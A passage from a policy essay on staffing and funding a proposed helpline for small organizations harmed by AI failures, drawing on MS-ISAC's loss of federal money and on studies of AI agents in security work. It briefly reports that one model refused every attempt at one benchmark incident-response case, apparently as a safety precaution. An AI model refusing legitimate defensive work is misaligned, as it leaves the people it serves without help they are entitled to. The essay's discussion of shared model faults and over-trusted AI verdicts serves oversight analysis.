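Suppose a country has one million small deployers, one in a hundred asks for help each year, and each case takes six hours of staff time. That makes 10,000 cases and 60,000 hours of work. An employee has about 1,500 hours a year for cases after holidays, illness, training and meetings, so the center needs 40 people:

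*staff = deployers × share asking for help × hours per case ÷ hours per employee*

All four numbers are assumptions. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Low value | High value | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share asking for help | 0.3% | 14.1% | 12 to 564 |
| Hours per case | 2 | 20 | 13 to 133 |
| Number of small deployers | 500,000 | 2 million | 20 to 80 |
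| Hours per employee | 1,700 | 1,300 | 35 to 46 |

Doubling any of the first three numbers doubles the staff, but the share asking for help matters most because it is by far the least certain. Its low value is the rate at which French businesses and associations used their national cyber service in 2025, and its high value is the rate for French local authorities. Shops and clinics would probably be much closer to the low value, at least until the helpline became well known. A center should therefore open with perhaps a dozen people and hire more as calls come in.

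The six-hour average could also come from a mix in which two-thirds of cases take one hour each and one-third take 16. The long cases would then account for almost 90% of the work. If better scripts and tools reduced the share of long cases from a third to a quarter, the average would fall to 4.75 hours and the staff needed from 40 to 32.

A small center's staffing depends more on its opening hours than on its caseload. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one telephone seat open at all times takes 5.8 employees, or about six. *Tool Aids Small Businesses ID, Protect Against Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) reports that North Carolina has more than a million small businesses. If about 23% of them use AI, as the smallest American employers do, the same assumptions give a team of nine, six of whom would be needed to cover the phone. Those six could work on other cases between calls, but some work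 can't be done while covering a phone. Neighboring states could share a night line, and each could keep its own specialists for the daytime.

A national center, by contrast, would often get too many calls for one person to answer. Its 10,000 cases a year average 27 a day, which means almost 14 hours of calls a day if each first call lasts half an hour. Most people will call during office hours, so the center would need two or three people answering calls in the daytime.

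### When a year's cases arrive in one day

The calculation so far assumes that cases arrive at a steady rate. But if a developer released a faulty model update that affected 1% of the million deployers on the same day, 10,000 organizations would need help at once, as many as the center expected in a year. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromised model or update channel can create a common risk for otherwise unrelated organizations. An accidental fault in an update can create the same risk.

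Forty people working eight hours a day would need 188 working days to handle 60,000 hours of cases. Three measures could shorten this a great deal.

| Approach | Hours of work | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 40 staff handle every case separately | 60,000 | 188 |
| They diagnose the fault once, then spend two hours with each caller | 20,000 | 63 |
| A mass warning also lets nine in ten deployers manage alone | 2,000 | 6 |
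| 200 reserves and borrowed staff also join in | 2,000 | 1 |

Nine in ten is a hopeful guess, but the mass warning would still be the most useful measure unless it failed badly. It needs only a few sentences: which product is affected, how to switch off the feature, what to save, and how to find the people who may have received bad answers. The vendor can put it on every customer's control panel within minutes. The center should also be able to send it through IT providers and professional associations, in case the vendor is slow or unwilling.

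**Reserves** are trained people with other jobs who have agreed in advance to help. CERT/CC relied on such people in its early years, as the US states with volunteer corps do now. Reserves for an AI center could mostly be generalists, because a mass failure has to be diagnosed only once but generates thousands of telephone calls. They would need a few hours' practice each year and employers willing to release them at short notice.

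**Mutual aid** means centers agree to take one another's calls. It works well after a local disaster but less well for AI failures, since one update can cause problems for both centers' callers at the same time. A center should look for partners whose callers use different products, or for cyber response teams and consumer helplines that could take the simpler calls.

All of this depends on somebody noticing that the cases are connected. If the center normally gets 27 calls a day about hundreds of products, five calls about the same product in one morning should raise an alarm. Whoever answers the phone has to record the product's name and the date of its last change, even when the caller considers them irrelevant.

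The 10,000 calls may not all come on the first day. The clinic took three weeks to notice its faulty assistant, and others might take longer or never call. This delay would make the center's work easier, but patients would keep getting bad advice in the meantime.

### What AI systems can already do

AI could make each employee more productive, and there is now decent evidence of this from security work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving et al., 2026) describes 14 months in the security team of a large American university. Two researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI agent that reads an alert, looks up the relevant records and drafts a report. The team had 10 to 20 part-time students, two full-time analysts and two managers, so it was a fairly good model for an AI response center with a small budget.

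Experienced analysts could use the agent during the last four months, and in more than 90% of cases they reused its output in their final reports. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per case. This estimate is rough because it relies on how long the analysts said manual work used to take, and there was no control group. The agent ran on the university's own equipment, and people made every final decision. It could read records but not change them, so a mistake would waste an investigation without damaging anything.

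At an AI response center, such an agent could sort transcripts, build a timeline and fill in the report to the vendor. If these tasks take two of the six hours in an average case, and the agent saves 40% of that time, the center needs 35 people instead of 40. The saving is useful but much smaller than the uncertainty about how many people will call.

AI agents are weaker at complete investigations. In *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers attacked ten cloud computers and gave 23 models a copy of each disk and the alerts from a security product. Each model had to work out what had happened and write a repair plan. The security product missed 60% to 70% of the attacks' traces, so the models had to search for them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0% for finding problems and 65.7% for its repair plans. No model completely solved any case. The models typically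 recommended the obvious first step, such as stopping a malicious program, but left out replacing the stolen passwords or checking that the business's service still worked.

These scores date from July 2026, and newer models probably do better. The score for repair plans had risen from 56.4% with Opus 4.5 to 65.7% with Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 also refused every attempt at one of the ten cases, apparently as a safety precaution, and its averages leave that case out. A center that relied on one model could discover in the middle of a call that the model won't help with a particular kind of incident.

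Two other studies concern recovery. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) recovered 23% faster than other models, but only in simulation. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) tests an agent's plans on a simulated copy of the network before using them. On a test network of 33 components, its rate of successful recovery was 18 to 31 percentage points higher than that of leading models working without the copy. A vendor could test a repair on a copy of the booking assistant before patients use the repaired version, but a clinic has no such copy.

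Both of these studies deal with security incidents, as do SecRespond and *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a benchmark of 25 simulated incidents. None of them tests whether an agent can explain why a chatbot gives bad advice when no one has attacked it, so their results may not carry over to most of a center's cases.

Small businesses can already use some AI tools directly, such as CyberCoach NC, a free chatbot that answers security questions for any business registered in North Carolina. Ten students at North Carolina State University helped build it with the networking company Cisco and the state's technology department, which hosts it. gHale reports that it came out in late October 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. It focuses on prevention and requires owners to log in with a state business account, which would be a nuisance in an emergency. But it could easily help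 a clinic manager fill in a preparation page and write down how to switch off the booking assistant.

### When the helper has the same fault

A center's AI assistant may run on the same model as the product it is investigating. Suppose the clinic's booking assistant has given 30 dangerous answers, and the center uses its own assistant to find them in the transcripts. An assistant that misses 5% of dangerous answers would normally overlook one or two. But if both products run on a model that wrongly treats a combination of drugs as safe, the center's assistant could overlook nearly all 30. If the errors came from the clinic's leaflets instead, the same assistant might easily find the bad answers once it has a proper drug reference. The center usually can't tell which is the case until it has finished the diagnosis.

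A person who checks the AI's work won't reliably catch its errors. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft product on 167 security analysts, who had to pick out malicious emails from those that employees had reported. With the AI agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of the gain came from letting analysts skip the emails that the agent had judged harmless. But when analysts did look at a malicious email that the agent had judged harmless, they missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without AI.

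The experimenters had to create these wrong verdicts because the agent made no mistakes on the sample. Still, the result suggests that AI may raise the urgency of a helpline case, but only a person should judge a case harmless, preferably before seeing the AI's verdict. For questions about drugs, that person should be a pharmacist. A second model from another developer would also help, though models trained on similar text may share some mistakes.

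The other objection is that the assistant's supplier may be a party to the case. If the center uses a developer's model to decide whether that developer or the vendor caused the harm, the losing side will have grounds to question the finding, even if it is right. The center would also be sending a clinic's evidence to a company that may later face the clinic in court. The center can mostly solve the second problem by running a model on its own equipment, as the university team did. Staff should address the first by writing the findings on cause themselves and recording which AI tools they used.

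These objections apply much more strongly to diagnosis than to first aid. A chatbot that reads out an approved warning doesn't need to judge who was at fault, and it can talk to thousands of people at once. It would be most valuable on the day of a mass failure, when even 240 people could not answer every call. It should run on a different model from the one that failed, and the center should keep the script on paper in case both models fail. Anyone who is hurt or in distress should still reach a person.

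## Who would pay for it?

A team of 40 would cost $8 million a year, assuming $200,000 per person for salary, benefits, equipment and office space. That is $8 a year for each of the million small deployers in the caseload calculation. No center could collect that from a million organizations that have mostly never heard of it, even though few dental practices would refuse to pay $8. Either someone else would have to pay, or the organizations that join would have to pay much more than $8 each.

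### Why those who need help most buy least of it

An organization normally joins a response center only if it expects to gain more than the fee, but its membership also protects others. When a dental practice reports a dangerous answer from an AI tool, other practices can switch the feature off, although members of sharing centers often fail to make such reports. The practice's own patients benefit too, though their injuries may never cost the practice anything.

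Suppose a center charges each member the cost of serving it. In the table, a member's own benefit is its chance of a serious AI failure in a given year, multiplied by the money the center's help would save it. The figures are invented.

| Member | Fee | Own expected benefit | Benefit to others | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group, 4,000 staff | $10,000 | 50% × $60,000 = $30,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
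| School, 60 staff | $1,500 | 4% × $30,000 = $1,200 | $800 | No |
| Dental practice, 6 staff | $500 | 1% × $20,000 = $200 | $500 | No |

Each membership is worth more in total than it costs, but only the hospital group joins, and it is the most likely to have its own engineers. Halving the fees would bring in the school, which would pay $750 for a benefit of $1,200. The practice would still stay out because its $250 fee would exceed its $200 benefit.

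Real small organizations may be even less likely to join. An owner who has never noticed an AI failure may assume there is no chance of one, and a charity may not have $500 to spend even on something that would save it $5,000. Some of a center's costs also don't depend on how many members it has. A telephone line staffed day and night takes about six employees, or $1.2 million a year. That is $120 per member with 10,000 members but $1,200 with 1,000, so each departure raises the cost per remaining member.

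### When MS-ISAC began to charge

The closest thing to an experiment is MS-ISAC, the information sharing center for American state and local governments, including public schools and hospitals. For about 20 years, federal money let members join for free. The government withdrew that money in stages in 2025, as Cybersecurity Dive describes. In February it took back about $1 million, effectively shutting down an election security group. In March it canceled another $10 million for work it considered redundant. In August it barred state and local governments from spending federal cybersecurity grants on membership. The remaining funding expired on September 30.

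The March cut is especially relevant to an AI response center because help for victims was among the first things the government stopped paying for. The cut ended federal funding for incident response and threat analysis but kept it for many network sensors and for blocking malicious addresses, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* (2025). The nonprofit operator kept the services going with about $1 million a month of its own money.

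CISA (2025) called September 30 the agreement's "planned end" and pointed local governments to grants and to its own free tools and advice. The agreement was due to end that day, but OMB's *State, Local, Tribal and Territorial Security Operations Center/Information Sharing and Analysis Center*, the government's record of the program, shows that CISA had expected to award a new two-year agreement starting then. A CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had "nothing new" to offer in the near future to make up for the loss.

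The new fees depended on the size of a government's budget, starting at $1,495 a year for budgets under $25 million. The news site StateScoop reported that smaller governments could ask for six months of deferred billing, a 50% discount or free membership. Two-thirds of states initially told the operator that their own fee was too high. StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026) adds that the fees came after some states had set their budgets.

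Cybersecurity Dive reported that by June 2026 membership had fallen about 70%, from 18,574 to 5,618. All 56 states and territories had been members, and 23 remained. About 2,700 local bodies had joined individually. Another 2,895 belonged because 15 states had bought statewide memberships covering all their local governments.

Statewide memberships now supply just over half of the members, so they have been the most effective replacement for federal money. A town in one of these states doesn't have to decide whether to pay $1,495, but it still has to sign up, and most apparently don't. The Center for Internet Security's *2025 Year in Review* states that 12 statewide memberships extended protection to nearly 28,000 organizations. That figure must include every eligible organization, because even 15 states had produced only 2,895 members by June. If both figures are right, about nine in ten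 organizations that could have joined for free hadn't. An AI center would have the same problem if it required registration, which is a good reason to help anyone who calls.

The operator also subsidizes some of its smallest members. Of 1,592 members with budgets under $25 million, 254 had free or discounted membership in June. The other 1,338 evidently paid full price or had a state that paid it for them. This is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of the theory, since many small governments think the service is worth buying. But the operator would not say how long the subsidies would last.

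### Data, staff and Kentucky's decision

In June the operator was still collecting security data from roughly 400,000 devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors, with only slight declines, and its chief executive, John Gilligan, said the quality was as good as before. One explanation is that most of the organizations that left had contributed little data, which fits the idea that small members mainly receive warnings. Another is that thousands of organizations had neither paid nor canceled, and the operator had only just begun to disconnect them, so the data could still get worse.

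Staffing suffered more. The operator cut jobs and automated some of the work, and new members now take a self-guided tour of a website instead of a welcome session with a person. An experienced security manager may prefer the website, but a session with a person would probably be more useful to a town clerk with no technical training.

Unlike most members that left, Kentucky did so because it had reviewed its own cybersecurity programs and decided that membership "did not represent an effective return on investment", a spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive. This may well be right for Kentucky's state agencies if they already had similar protection, but a state that counts only its own return overlooks the value of its reports to other states, and possibly what its small towns lose. When Washington State left because of a budget deficit, nearly 500 local bodies lost access to shared information.

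The government has since relaxed the rule on grants. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reports that recipients could buy individual services from MS-ISAC, but not a membership that bundled several services. An undated notice from the operator, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, says grants can now pay for membership too. But the grant program has expired. In November, technology officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still asking Congress to renew it, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

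Senator Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill, the *Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act* (2026), would go much further. It would give MS-ISAC $50 million a year and require it to offer free membership to every state or local body that applies, and to give priority to recruiting bodies without cybersecurity staff. Warner introduced the bill on June 8, and the Senate referred it to a committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January, somebody will have to reintroduce it.

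### What the MS-ISAC case cannot show

Nobody seems to have compared attacks on the governments that left MS-ISAC with attacks on those that stayed, so the fall in membership doesn't show how much harm followed. The usual evidence for MS-ISAC's value is a count of its activity. In August 2025, for example, a coalition of state and local government organizations (2025) told Congress that MS-ISAC's services had detected more than 43,000 potential attacks in 2024 and prevented 25 billion connections to malicious sites. Some of those attacks would have done serious damage, but others would have failed anyway or been caught by the members' own security software.

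The case doesn't isolate the effect of price either. The fees came at a bad time in the budget cycle, the government had barred grant money, and the operator had less money for recruiting. Some of the original 18,574 members may have joined because membership was free and then hardly used it. Members that left could also keep some benefits. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’: Cyber info-sharing center begins ‘next chapters’* describes a free program that lets any eligible organization meet its peers, attend events and see the center's data.

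A researcher could test the effect of membership by comparing similar small towns on either side of the Tennessee-Kentucky border. Tennessee paid for a year's membership for all its local governments from October 2025, according to the State of Tennessee's *Cyber Communication 2025* (2025), while Kentucky left. The comparison could count ransomware attacks, days without services and insurance claims. The two states may differ in other ways, and a year may be too short to see much, but this would still be better evidence than a count of blocked connections.

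### Setting $8 beside MS-ISAC's budget

Any estimate of MS-ISAC's federal funding per member depends on which funding total one uses. Congress appropriated $27 million for 2025, according to StateScoop's *Sen. Mark Warner to introduce bill to restore MS-ISAC funding* (2026), and a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2022) gives almost the same amount for fiscal 2021. CISA offered $43 million for the year from September 30, 2023, in its official funding notice, *State, Local, Tribal and Territorial Security Operations Center* (2023). An audit record reproduced in ProcurementExpress' *Audit 355725* (2025) shows that the operator spent $36.9 million of federal money in 2024. Cybersecurity Dive describes a $48.5 million annual agreement.

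| Figure | Amount | Per member, at 18,574 members |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for 2025 | $27.0 million | $1,450 |
| The operator's federal spending in 2024 | $36.9 million | $1,990 |
| CISA's funding notice, 2023–24 | $43.0 million | $2,320 |
| Annual agreement, as Cybersecurity Dive reports it | $48.5 million | $2,610 |

The $43 million also covered a separate center for election offices, which probably explains much of the gap. The $27 million is the best-supported figure for MS-ISAC alone, so the best estimate is about $1,450 per member. This is very close to the lowest new fee but about 180 times the $8 for an AI response center.

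The comparison makes the AI center look far cheaper than it is. The $8 figure averages the cost over every small deployer in the country, 99% of which would not call in a given year, while the $1,450 figure averages it over only the organizations that had signed up. The United States has roughly 90,000 local governments, so MS-ISAC's $27 million comes to at most about $300 per eligible organization.

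MS-ISAC's money also paid for different services. Its members got sensors, security software and an operations center that monitored their networks all year. Direct help with incidents was a small part of the work. Its response team handled between 164 and 171 cases a year from 2014 to 2016, and resolved 74 in 2025, after the government had cut the team's funding. The AI center would do no monitoring and would spend nearly all its money on about 10,000 cases, at $800 each. Cost per case is the more useful number for an AI center because it can be compared with the price of hiring a consultant for six hours.

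The $8 million estimate is only as reliable as the caseload estimate it is based on. The center would cost $2.4 million using the low estimate of the share of deployers who ask for help, and $113 million using the high estimate. The budget also leaves out advertising, outside lawyers and payments to reserves during a mass failure.

### One contract behind the CVE list

The CVE list of software flaws has one main funder, as MS-ISAC did. In mid-April 2025 MITRE, which runs the list, warned that federal support was about to end. CISA extended the contract after only hours of public alarm, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials commit to supporting top vulnerability cataloging program*.

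Accounts of the cause differ. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman wrote for CISA that there had been "no funding issue", only a contract administration problem that the agency resolved in time. Even if he is right, this should worry anyone planning a similar service, because a late signature could have stopped the work just as a budget cut would. By then, 453 organizations around the world could assign CVE numbers, but the program still depended on one contract.

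In August 2025 a CISA official promised that the agency would "continue to fund the CVE Program", but a promise from an official is weaker than a multi-year budget. The program was still working in November 2026, when vendors assigned CVE numbers to the file-name flaw on Apple computers.

CVE may have been rescued so quickly because large companies and the government use it every day. MS-ISAC's supporters, including counties, mayors and sheriffs, lobbied for months and lost. An AI center for shops and clinics would have even less influence, so it should not rely on a public outcry to save it. MS-ISAC lasted through most of 2025 because its operator had money of its own. A reserve of six months' costs, or $4 million for the 40-person team, would give the AI center time to find another funder.

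### Five ways to pay

Funding for an AI incident response center should let it serve organizations that cannot pay, continue through a change of government, and leave the center free to blame whoever caused a failure. No source meets all three requirements well.

| Source | Reaches those who cannot pay? | Survives a change of government? | Independent of those it may blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation | Yes | Poorly, with one funder | Mostly |
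| Member fees | No | Yes | Mostly, unless vendors join |
| Levy on developers | Yes | Fairly well, once in law | Only with safeguards |
| Insurance premiums | Only if insured | Yes | Partly |
| Philanthropy | Yes, while it lasts | Usually | Depends on the donor |

**Tax funding** reached the most organizations in the MS-ISAC case, but the federal government ended two decades of support in about seven months. Sharing the cost among many governments would be safer. With 15 states splitting the $8 million equally, the center would lose about $530,000 if one withdrew, rather than the full amount. A tax-funded center could criticize developers fairly freely, but it might hesitate to criticize a government department whose own system had failed.

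**Member fees** leave out the dental practice in the example. They could still pay for extras, such as training for IT providers or exercises for hospital groups, while the helpline stays free. The center would have to make sure its largest customers didn't get their calls answered first.

**A levy on developers** would charge the companies whose products cause the failures. One cent for every $100 of AI sales would raise $8 million from $80 billion of sales. Developers would probably pass the cost on to customers, but the increase would be too small to notice. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints about financial firms, has similar funding. Consumers use it for free, and the firms pay an annual levy and a fee for most cases, whether or not they win.

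A center might go easy on the companies that pay its staff. The law could prevent most of this by keeping developers off the center's board and having a tax authority collect the levy at a fixed rate, so that a company could not punish a critical finding by withholding payment. A fee for each case would give vendors a reason to prevent failures, but a mass failure could bankrupt a vendor with five employees in a day, so it would be better to cap the fee or charge only the largest companies. A levy on sales also misses developers that give their models away, and developers abroad may be hard to charge. A legislature would have to pass the levy first, and the industry would lobby against it.

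**Insurance premiums** are an attractive source of funding because insurers already have a reason to care about incident response. Cybersecurity Dive notes that insurers consider membership of a sharing center and access to outside response support when they set terms for local governments. If a quarter of small deployers had suitable policies, a charge of $32 per policy would cover the $8 million. However, insurers may prefer their own response panels, and organizations without insurance would pay nothing but might not get help. An insurer could also cover both the clinic and the vendor, which would give it an interest in how the center divided the blame.

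**Philanthropy** can start quickly but rarely pays for a permanent service. The Packard Foundation's *Center for Internet Security Inc* (2026) records a grant of $1 million over two years to the election center that lost its federal money. That $500,000 a year would pay for two and a half people on the AI team. *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) describes a larger program, in which the consultancy Accenture, the security firm Dragos and the training body SANS are spending $10 million on free help for up to 500 small utilities, or $20,000 each. This could help those utilities a lot, but about 97% of American utilities are small enough to qualify, so most will have to find help elsewhere.

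Dragos is giving the utilities its monitoring tools, which is generous and also promotes its products. An AI developer might make a similar offer to a response center. MS-ISAC's operator, the Center for Internet Security, already has its pilot with OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this has affected the operator's judgment. But a center that relied on a developer's free tools would have a conflict of interest if a school's chatbot, built on that developer's model, gave a child dangerous advice.

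The levy comes closest to meeting all three requirements, but it could take years to pass and would be hard to justify before anyone knows how many organizations would call. A one-year trial with a dozen people would cost about $2.4 million. Several foundations or state governments could share the cost, provided none of them also sold the products the center would investigate.
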